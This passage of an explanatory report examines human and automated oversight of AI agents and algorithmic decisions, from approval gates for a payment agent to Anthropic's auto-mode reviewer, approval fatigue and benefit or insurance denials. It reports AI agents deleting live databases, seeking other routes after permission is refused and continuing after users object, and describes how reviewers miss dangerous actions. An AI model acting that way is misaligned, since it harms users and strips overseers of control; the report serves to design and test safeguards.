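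The backups also seemed at first to be gone. Crane wrote that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so the one command deleted both, and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. He restored that copy. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

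Railway also kept copies at another site in case of a disaster, and it used these to recover the database. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Crane confirmed that he got his data back. The off-site copies kept PocketOS from permanently losing three months of records, but they didn't help its customers that Saturday, because more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. A company can't include a backup in its recovery plans if it doesn't know the backup exists and has never tried to restore it.

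People also delete the wrong volume. On 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same command (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. If the customer had used Railway's website, the company would have kept the volume for 48 hours and sent a link to restore it. Railway knew about this difference but removed it only after the PocketOS deletion. It now delays every volume deletion by 48 hours and also delays deleting the backups.

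This delay is a holding period, and it suits a live database because everyone notices at once when the database disappears. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. An approval gate would have required someone to recognise the danger in advance, which is harder. Nolan reports that Claude Code erased the live network and database of an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who had let it make changes to his website from start to finish. A setup mistake on his new laptop had made the live system look like duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev didn't know about the mistake either, so he might well have approved the deletion if the agent had asked. He eventually recovered his data with help from AWS support.

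A 48-hour delay would do little to protect the manufacturer's design drawings, because months might pass before anyone noticed that one was missing. The manufacturer needs to keep its backups for at least that long, under a login that neither the agent nor its engineer can use. It should also restore a few drawings every quarter to check that the copies work. With those backups, it could again let the agent delete old files without an engineer's approval for each one.

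## Approval gates: whether people catch bad actions and whether software obeys them

Backups can restore a deleted drawing but not €40,000 sent to a fraudster, so the manufacturer is considering an approval gate that would hold each of its riskiest payments until the accounts clerk approves or rejects it. Amazon made peer review mandatory after an outage involving a change that reportedly nobody else had to approve. A second person helps only if she recognises a bad action and the software carries out her decision. Tests published in 2026 found cases where people missed bad actions and cases where software didn't carry out their decisions.

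### From request to payment

Suppose the agent proposes at 10:00 to pay €40,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed last week. A sound gate handles the request in six steps:

1. Decide whether the payment needs a person's approval.
2. Store the request, so that it is still waiting if the software restarts.
3. Show the clerk what the payment will do.
4. Tie her approval to this payment and no other.
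5. Check just before release that the conditions for paying still hold.
6. Release the payment once if she approved it, and cancel it if she rejected it or didn't answer in time.

Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft whose agents browse websites, run code and handle files (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). Its developers label every type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before taking an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with one that never is, such as scrolling down a page. Clicking a button is labelled "maybe", so a separate language model assesses the particular click and determines whether the system should ask.

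Adding a payment to the bank's batch is a "maybe", because anyone with access can still remove it until 16:00. The manufacturer could sort its payments with simple rules instead of a language model, sending the clerk every payment that goes to a new supplier, goes to a recently changed bank account or exceeds €10,000. Such rules are easy to test, but they miss any risk their author didn't think of. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a risk score from a platform that helps chains of shops manage their operations. The score combines the type of operation, the number of records affected, whether the task crosses organisational boundaries and how often similar tasks have failed. It doesn't include the amount of money involved, so a single payment would get the same low score at €40 as at €40,000. The platform wasn't designed for paying suppliers, but a company that adopts a ready-made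 score should check for such gaps.

The same platform saves risky requests to permanent storage while they wait for approval. If a gate keeps requests only in memory, a restart can erase them, and the clerk won't know that a supplier was waiting for her answer.

Approval requests often show a command without its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files, and such requests contributed to 31 of them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the command isn't enough. In its example, the same command for clearing out old files and rebuilding a program deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code in another. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment, records what changed and passes a short report to a language model. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores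 the earlier state.

With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks in one set of tests ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for six existing systems, most of which judged only text. When the researchers hid the harm inside an innocent-looking tool, the rates were 7.8% with Caper and at least 35.3% with the other systems. The researchers were testing their own system and ran each task once. They also used a model as the reviewer, so the results don't show how much a person would improve with Caper. But a person who reads only the command can't tell the two projects apart either.

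The clerk can't try out a real payment and then take it back, so the clerk needs a preview that shows the payee, the account number, when that number changed and which account received the last payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that approval requests also show whether an action is recoverable. For a payment, that means showing when it becomes final.

A preview can also reveal errors that permission checks miss. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) ran 25 trials on a business application. With their safety layers switched off, the AI twice changed the wrong record. The application accepted both changes because the user had permission to make them and the requests were correctly formed. Similarly, if the manufacturer has two suppliers called Meyer, the payment software will pay either one.

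The clerk's approval must also apply only to what she saw. A log entry that she approved a payment at 11:20 doesn't show whether the amount changed at 11:30. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each approval with a fingerprint of the approved item, a code computed from its contents that changes if they do. The record also includes the rules in force and the evidence the reviewer saw. Immediately before the action, a separate component compares the record with the pending action and blocks the action if they differ. Only that component holds the credential needed to act. More generally, an agent must not control its own approval channel.

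If the bank's system doesn't reply, the component should retry with the same reference number, so that the bank can recognise the repeat and pay only once. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested part of their design on 999 artificial workflows without an error, but they haven't compared it with a gate in daily use. They also point out that a valid approval doesn't show that the reviewer decided correctly.

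If the clerk hasn't answered by the time the batch is sent, the payment should be held, in line with IMDA's advice to deny an action when nobody can be reached. A rejection should cover the invoice as well as the individual request. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to act when someone refuses permission, so the clerk could otherwise find the same payment in her queue the next morning.

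### Anthropic's test of human approval

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that an automated reviewer would take over most of these decisions. It also reported an experiment that compared the reviewer with people.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The vendor changed only the text on the screen, so approving the request did no damage.

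Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer stopped 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers stopped six that it allowed. That means both stopped 137 and neither stopped the other 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer stopped alone.

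The testers did even worse on the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed, stopping 5% of them compared with 15% of the rest. The manufacturer should therefore be careful about multiplying error rates when it combines two checks. If software misses half of all forged invoices and the clerk misses half, together they miss a quarter only if their errors are independent, which they may not be because a good forgery may well fool both.

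### How far the result carries over

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result, since the automated reviewer lets customers leave its agents running for hours. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% may depend heavily on which ones it chose. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side stopped during the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

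The testers were working on an invented project, so they lost nothing by approving the deletion of a database. Engineers who would have to restore their own systems would probably do better, perhaps much better. The decline over the session may also have more than one cause. Testers who click without reading get through more requests, so unless the vendor placed the dangerous command at random, the testers who saw it late may have included a larger share of careless ones.

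Evidence from real use points in the same direction as the experiment, although it also comes from Anthropic. Users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, but that figure proves little by itself because most requests are probably harmless. It is more telling that 62% of users had at some point switched off approval or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started without any approval requests.

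Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This supports the experiment's result only weakly, because a language model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. Those who did the riskiest work may have preferred manual approval.

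The manufacturer can't assume that its clerk would catch 13.6% of bad payments. She might catch more, because she knows her suppliers and would have to explain a loss to her manager, or fewer, because she would have 300 invoices a day to check if every payment went through the gate. The experiment shows that a gate can miss most dangerous actions even though its log contains a person's approval for each one, so the company has to measure the clerk's catch rate itself.

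### Approval fatigue in code review

Independent researchers have found a milder decline in attention among people who review AI-written code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects. Approvals rose from 27.9% of the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% of the latest tenth. Comments per review on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

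Yu and colleagues think habit is a likelier explanation for the rising approval rates than improvement in the agents, though they can't establish the cause. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and changes didn't get smaller over time. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. The agents may still have improved, as all four main ones received updates during 2025 and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality.

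Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code may not reveal what they missed, such as the agent opening a file of passwords along the way. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. But it gives companies little reason to expect a warning email to fix the problem.

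Reviewers who make an effort can still check the wrong things. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 people who oversaw agents at work. They ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although they found far more defects in some tasks than in others. An "Are you sure?" button would therefore add very little protection. It would help the clerk more to be told to phone the supplier, using a number from an old invoice, whenever the bank details have changed.

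### Asking fewer and better questions

Claude Code also shows users plans for whole tasks, and they reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That can't explain the whole difference, because users may also reject a safe plan to get a different design. Still, a plan gives the reviewer something to assess. Magentic-UI also lets the user edit a plan, and its agents don't start until the user accepts it.

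For the invoice agent, the equivalent of a plan is a one-page summary of the day's batch. It could show the total, any new suppliers and how the amounts compare with last month's. The clerk would notice a batch twice the usual size, but one forged invoice among 300 would hardly change the total, so she should also approve the risky payments one at a time.

That requires a rule for which payments may skip the gate, and such a rule can exempt many cases that need review. Bindschaedler and colleagues applied two rules to records of past human reviews. One let changes to software documentation through without review, and nearly all the reviews skipped using this rule had ended in approval. The other exempted short machine translations that had passed automatic checks. For about 63% of these translations, skipping review would have given a different result from the human reviewer's decision. Many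 of the reviewers' edits may have been stylistic, but the translations were not ready to publish without review. Before relying on its own rule, the manufacturer should test it on last year's invoices and count how many known errors would have skipped the gate.

Limiting what the agent can do also reduces the number of questions. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of the responses. If the bank refuses any agent payment that exceeds €500 or goes to an account not on a fixed list, the clerk has little reason to approve small payments one by one.

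### Letting software approve

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it has to infer what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, while a language model checks riskier ones, such as shell commands. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification can't affect the decision.

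The check starts with a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. In tests on Anthropic's own data, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, up to 150 of the 37,500 daily tool calls in the manufacturer's example would be wrongly blocked. Most would need no human attention, because Claude usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

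The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, about nine of which got through, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had correctly identified the danger but had wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the change's history. The commands in the experiment with testers were clearly dangerous, which may be why the automated reviewer did better there.

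In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026), Ji, Li and colleagues found that the automated reviewer missed 81% of dangerous actions in tasks they had deliberately made ambiguous. These tasks were much harder than those in ordinary use.

Anthropic says that the automated reviewer is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". Its August announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is compatible with the testers' poor results, because the testers were answering a long series of mostly routine requests. It helps only if high-stakes changes are rare enough for the user to read each one properly.

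According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started with the automated reviewer by default, though some configurations still started with manual approval. An inventory entry written in the spring, such as "asks the user before acting", may therefore be out of date even if nobody at the company changed a setting.

The manufacturer can't assume the 89% figure applies to its payments either. Anthropic built its reviewer to judge the actions of coding agents, and a forged invoice may contain nothing that looks like a dangerous command. A model that compares each invoice with the supplier's history might do well, but the manufacturer would have to test it on the same planted cases as the clerk.

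### When Reject doesn't stop the action

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, a November 2026 preprint, Deng, Lu and colleagues tested whether software stops actions a reviewer has rejected and completes those the reviewer has approved. They checked what changed in the affected system and ignored what the agent or the dashboard reported.

Some of their tests used public workflows for n8n, a tool that links applications so that, for example, an incoming email can trigger a draft reply. The researchers selected 100 workflows with an approval step and ran each twice on the same content, once choosing Approve and once choosing Reject. They replaced the outside services with stand-ins, so nothing was sent. They could compare the two results fairly in 59 workflows, four of which carried out the action after Reject.

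Three of the four workflows waited for the reviewer's answer and then continued without checking what it was. One sent a reply to a customer, one put a video in the production queue and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its path for rejections, but that path set the item's status to "Approved", an error the researchers fixed by changing one word. All four workflows passed a check that an approval step was present, so an auditor who looked only for that step would have passed them too.

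The four failures are 6.8% of the 59 workflows, but that rate doesn't show how common the fault is in companies. Deng and colleagues chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, and a public workflow may have thousands of users or none.

Software can also lose actions that a person has approved. In one set of tests, CrewAI, a software toolkit for building agents, lost 336 of 672 approved actions when it resumed after waiting for a person. It had saved the approvals but did not put the approved steps back on its list of work to do. This happened where parallel branches of a workflow meet or where a workflow chooses between paths. The tests reused 42 proposals in many combinations, so the result doesn't mean that CrewAI users lose half of their approvals. CrewAI stopped all 672 rejected actions. When the researchers repaired a copy of the code, all 672 approved actions ran.

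A lost approval can cause harm even though the software does nothing at first. The clerk's screen shows "approved" but the supplier gets no money, so a colleague may pay the invoice by hand. If the software later recovers the lost step, the supplier gets paid twice. Losing an approval is worse if the approved action was meant to prevent harm. In a test of Google's Agent Development Kit, another such framework, a person approved two order cancellations in one combined reply, and the software carried out only one. When the approvals arrived separately, it carried out both.

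Software can also act on an approval after the reasons for it no longer apply. Using a framework called Agno, Deng and colleagues approved a bank transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Before the transfer ran, another payment used up part of the money. The transfer still went ahead in all four such tests with each of three language models. In another four tests, the user withdrew the first transfer and approved a different one, but the software executed the first before it processed the new message. A cancellation typed into a chat window may therefore fail to stop a payment.

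The language models were less of a problem in these tests than the software around them. In 300 simpler cases involving retail orders, the three models carried out none of the rejected actions and left seven of the approved ones unfinished. A company that blames the model when a rejected action is carried out anyway may therefore replace the wrong component.

Other evidence suggests that failed attempts to stop an agent make up a small but real share of failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures in the interaction between people and agents. In 60, nobody had a chance to intervene in time. In another 42, someone recognised the problem, but trying to stop the agent or hand the work to a person didn't restore control. Most often, the agent continued after the user had objected.

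### An acceptance test

The manufacturer can turn these failures into a test that the gate must pass before the agent handles real money. Until it passes, the agent should stay paused or only draft payments. The manufacturer can run the test in the bank's test environment, or with a stand-in that records payments without sending them. The tester should check the result there rather than on the dashboard, which may show only what the gate was supposed to do.

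| Test | What the tester does | The gate passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Presses Reject on every path that leads to a payment | No payment arrives, and the record says "rejected" |
| Approval | Approves two payments together, then two separately | All four arrive exactly once |
| Altered payment | Changes the amount or account number after approval | The gate refuses and asks again |
| Changed conditions | Cancels the invoice, or lowers the account balance, after approval | The gate refuses and asks again |
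| Withdrawal | Approves a payment, then takes the approval back before 16:00 | No payment arrives |
| Restart | Restarts the software with several requests waiting, then approves some and rejects others | Each decision takes effect once |
| Silence | Leaves a request unanswered until the deadline | No payment arrives, and someone gets a notice |
| Separation | Checks who can approve and who can release a payment | The agent can do neither by itself |

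Each test should cover every route through the workflow. Large invoices, foreign currencies and credit notes may each take a different route. A faulty route usually fails every time, so pressing Reject 100 times on a working route shows little about the others. The company should repeat the tests after every update to the agent, the framework or the payment software, because an update can break a working gate.

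The clerk needs a different kind of test because her performance varies from day to day. The company should plant false invoices in her ordinary queue and tell her that it does this, but not when. A second control must stop any planted invoice she approves from being paid. The false invoices should resemble the errors the company fears most, such as a changed account number, a duplicate or an order that nobody placed. If they all contain obvious spelling mistakes, the test will overstate how well she catches those errors.

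The result should include a separate catch rate for each workload. Suppose the company plants 30 false invoices over several weeks when the clerk gets 20 requests a day, and another 30 when she gets 300 a day. She catches 24 (80%) in the quiet weeks and three (10%) in the busy ones. With samples of 30, the true rates could plausibly be 63% to 90% and 4% to 26%. These ranges are wide, but they are far enough apart to show that workload affects how many she catches.

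In this invented example, the clerk catches 10% of the bad payments if she reviews all 300, but 80% of the bad ones among the 20 riskiest if she reviews only those. The narrow gate therefore stops more bad payments if those 20 include more than an eighth of all the bad ones. A rule that selects payments with changed bank details or new suppliers could plausibly pick out that share of fraudulent payments. It would pick out a much smaller share of payments with ordinary pricing errors, which can occur on any invoice.

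The measured catch rate will probably be somewhat too high. One false invoice a day among 20 is far more than the clerk would normally see, and people look harder when they expect to find something. The company should therefore plant few false invoices and run the test for longer. It should also count the good payments she rejects, because a clerk who rejected everything would also catch every false invoice.

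If a payment goes out after the clerk rejects it, the agent should stay paused until someone has fixed the fault, however attentive she is. If her catch rate is low, the company can give her fewer payments to review, improve what she sees, give her more time or tighten the limits on what the agent can pay. If none of these raises the rate enough, she is approving payments that she can't really check, and the company should withdraw the agent's access to the payment run.

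## Benefit and insurance decisions with a person nominally in charge

Benefit agencies and insurers also rely on people to check what software proposes, but they rarely insert false cases to see how many errors those people catch. The errors affect people outside the organisation, who may not know that software was involved. Michigan has better figures than most because it reviewed more than 60,000 accusations of benefit fraud and counted how many it had to withdraw.

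### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. MiDAS was rule-based software with no language model, but it could act alone, like an agent at level 4 of Gartner's scale.

According to Michigan Public (2015), MiDAS compared people's benefit applications with their employers' reports and flagged any mismatch. Many mismatches were innocent. For example, a welder might earn $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, then lose his job and claim benefits for the other eight. His employer would report $6,500 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so he would look as if he had been working while claiming benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance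 Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in one group of cases to this kind of averaging. MiDAS also lacked some of the data it needed. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a major fault in how the agency imported data into the $47 million system.

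According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire after flagging a case. One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and MiDAS could find fraud based on certain answers or if no answer came within ten days. Neither a mismatch nor a failure to reply shows the intent that fraud requires, and the questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended.

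The penalty was four times the amount of the supposed fraud, on top of repayment. If the welder had received $2,800 in benefits, he would owe $14,000 before interest. The state could take the money from his wages and tax refunds, and could refer him for prosecution if he didn't pay. Within about a year, the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million. Managers could easily have taken that growth to mean the software was catching cheats.

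In August 2015 the agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone. The following April the state's Auditor General found that it also needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). People can't easily rebut an accusation without knowing which week or employer it concerns.

### Error rates with and without an investigator

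The agency finished its review two years later. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives separate results for fraud findings made by the computer alone and those that also went to an investigator. Its table covers people who received a fraud penalty and didn't appeal.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed (approximate) |
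|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The 93% error rate given in many accounts comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had checked 22,427 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017). If those are among the 40,195 cases, the agency reversed about 75% of the rest.

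According to the agency, most of the people whose cases were reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but not to pay the penalty.

The table doesn't show how many errors the investigators prevented, because it leaves out everyone they cleared. The error rate was roughly half as high when they were involved, but they may have achieved much more than that, or nothing at all. If MiDAS sent them 100 people, 85 of them innocent, and they confirmed the 15 real frauds and wrongly confirmed 12 others, 44% of their findings would be wrong, but they would have protected 73 innocent people. Alternatively, the cases they received may have been stronger from the start, perhaps because people had already given suspicious answers. If only 44 of the 100 were innocent, investigators who approved every accusation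 would also have an error rate of 44%.

Knowing how many people the investigators cleared would help to distinguish these possibilities. A better test would have been to send a random half of the flagged cases to investigators and compare the results. It would also help to know what the investigators did. The agency says only that it referred these cases for "further review or action", and in May 2017 it described them as having "some level of staff involvement". That could mean interviewing the claimant and calling the employer, or spending a few minutes looking at the same averaged wages that had caused the computer's errors.

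Even on the most favourable reading, people were wrongly accused in about 9,900 or more cases that an investigator had handled. The number of people may be slightly lower, because some had more than one case. Correcting the wage calculation would have prevented many of these accusations before anyone had to review them.

### What repayment could not undo

In 2017 the agency was refunding $20.8 million. A later court settlement provided another $20 million, after people had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan (2024). The settlement refunds more than the plaintiffs wrongly paid, but the money came in 2024, too late to help with rent due in 2014. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the state also dropped criminal charges in 2017. This could not make up for the months that people had spent defending themselves.

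Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in 2015, but this didn't cancel the existing debts. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes a woman who said the agency had cleared her of fraud. The state had taken her $614 tax refund in 2017, and in 2021 it was still deducting nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks. An agency that pauses such a system also needs to suspend collection until it has reviewed the earlier decisions.

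### How Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches

In many American states, a company doctor has to review a health insurance claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, used software to flag claims that didn't match PxDx, its list of accepted tests and treatments for each diagnosis. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

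Internal records show that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 of them. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which may have encouraged them to work faster.

Nicholas van Terheyden, a physician, received a $350 bill for a blood test that Cigna called medically unnecessary, although the test had found a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

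Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happened after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. The point about timing is fair, because a patient who wins an appeal gets the money back, which makes these refusals easier to reverse than a decision to end a nursing home stay. But a patient who has just paid $350 for a test may well skip the next one.

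The explanation about faster payment fits less well with one of Cigna's own presentations. In 2014 the company was paying every claim for a nerve test without review. It estimated that if it added the test to the PxDx list, it would refuse over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it then added the test. PxDx may also have sped up many payments, but nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims it approved.

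In court, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". If it is just a list of permitted combinations, a company that inventories only AI might leave it out, although patients would receive the same refusals.

In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a proposed class action over Cigna's PxDx to proceed. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the surviving claims concern unfair competition and Cigna's duty to act in its members' interests, and Cigna's own requirement that a doctor assess medical need was central to the ruling. The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026 and coordinating witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). No court has decided whether the batch sign-off was lawful.

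### The lawsuit over nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case concerns older patients who are still receiving care. The company's subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing-facility stays for people with Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal health insurance for older Americans. A tool called nH Predict compares each patient with similar past patients and estimates, among other things, how long their stay will last.

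The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage, which UnitedHealth denies. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who may approve care but not refuse it. Only doctors, of whom the company employs about 122, can refuse care, and the company says they decide from Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool.

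If this account is accurate, the arrangement sensibly requires a more qualified person to refuse care than to approve it. But the tool could still influence the outcome. UnitedHealth says coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility, though they make the final choice of date. An estimate of 17 days may therefore lead to an earlier review of whether to end coverage, even if the doctor who decides never sees the estimate.

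Pressure on staff could matter more. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the health news site STAT reported on internal documents that set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. A coordinator who has to meet that goal can't freely disagree with the tool, whatever her job description says. The plaintiffs also claim that the company disciplined or fired staff who departed from the estimates, but this remains unproven.

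In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth's policy documents say that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and used nH Predict, what its internal AI review board did, and how it evaluated and paid the coordinators. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the tool's source code or the data behind it. The order does not rule on whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage.

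The documents about staff could reveal more than the code, because they may show whether coordinators and doctors had the time and freedom to disagree. They won't settle the matter soon. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In September the court extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others, so the trial may come later. UnitedHealth Group still denies liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

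### Appeals as late oversight

For many people, an appeal is the first time anyone examines their case properly. In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) looked at 19 Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reconsidered. Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 171 were reversed and 820 were never appealed.

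The 95% can't be taken as the error rate for all refusals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an appeal may include medical records that the first reviewer didn't have. Reversal rates also vary with the type of care. Healthcare Dive reports rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, where patients appealed about a third of refusals. The error rate among the 820 could be much lower than 95%, but even if only a third of those refusals were wrong, they would affect about 270 more patients.

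Lawyers and commentators have used similar figures to argue that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* explains that this number also comes from appealed refusals. The newsletter also cites the inspector general's finding that insurers reversed 97% of appealed refusals by naviHealth. That finding is a poor measure of nH Predict because it concerns admissions in 2024, and UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using the tool for admissions in May 2023. But it does suggest that something was wrong with naviHealth's first reviews, whichever tools the staff used.

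Michigan's review is unusual because it covered people who had not appealed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, and the agency later reversed 70% of the rest. The lack of an appeal was therefore very weak evidence that an accusation was correct. Some people never saw the notice, and others may have assumed that a government computer had the right figures. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. When so few people appeal, managers who judge a system by the number of complaints can miss almost all of its mistakes.

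Appeals can also come too late. According to the complaint against UnitedHealth, summarised in Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the company ended Dale Tetzloff's coverage after 20 days of stroke rehabilitation. An appeal extended it to 40 days, but his doctor had recommended 100, and he paid about $70,000 for further care. Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025) reports another family's claim that an 82-year-old man with a fractured back had to go home after repeated refusals and died there from a fall. These are allegations, and a court may find that the refusals were justified or didn't cause the harm. If the allegations are true, a later successful appeal could have refunded the families' costs but couldn't have given the patients the care they missed.

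An insurer can make appeals more useful by continuing to pay while it decides them, though this costs money when the refusal was right and encourages weak appeals. The insurer should also have independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Two hundred cases would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 40%, and the insurer could correct any mistakes the clinicians found.

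### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Software may assist, but it must use the patient's own medical history and may not rely solely on data about groups of people. Regulators can inspect the software. The law sets no minimum time for each case and doesn't require insurers to publish how often their doctors disagree with the software.

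It is unclear whether California has penalised any insurer under these provisions. An inspector could not rely on a doctor's signature to judge whether an insurer had complied, because doctors had signed Cigna's refusals too. Login records showing whether the doctor opened the file would be better evidence, as would the number of refusals each doctor signed per hour.

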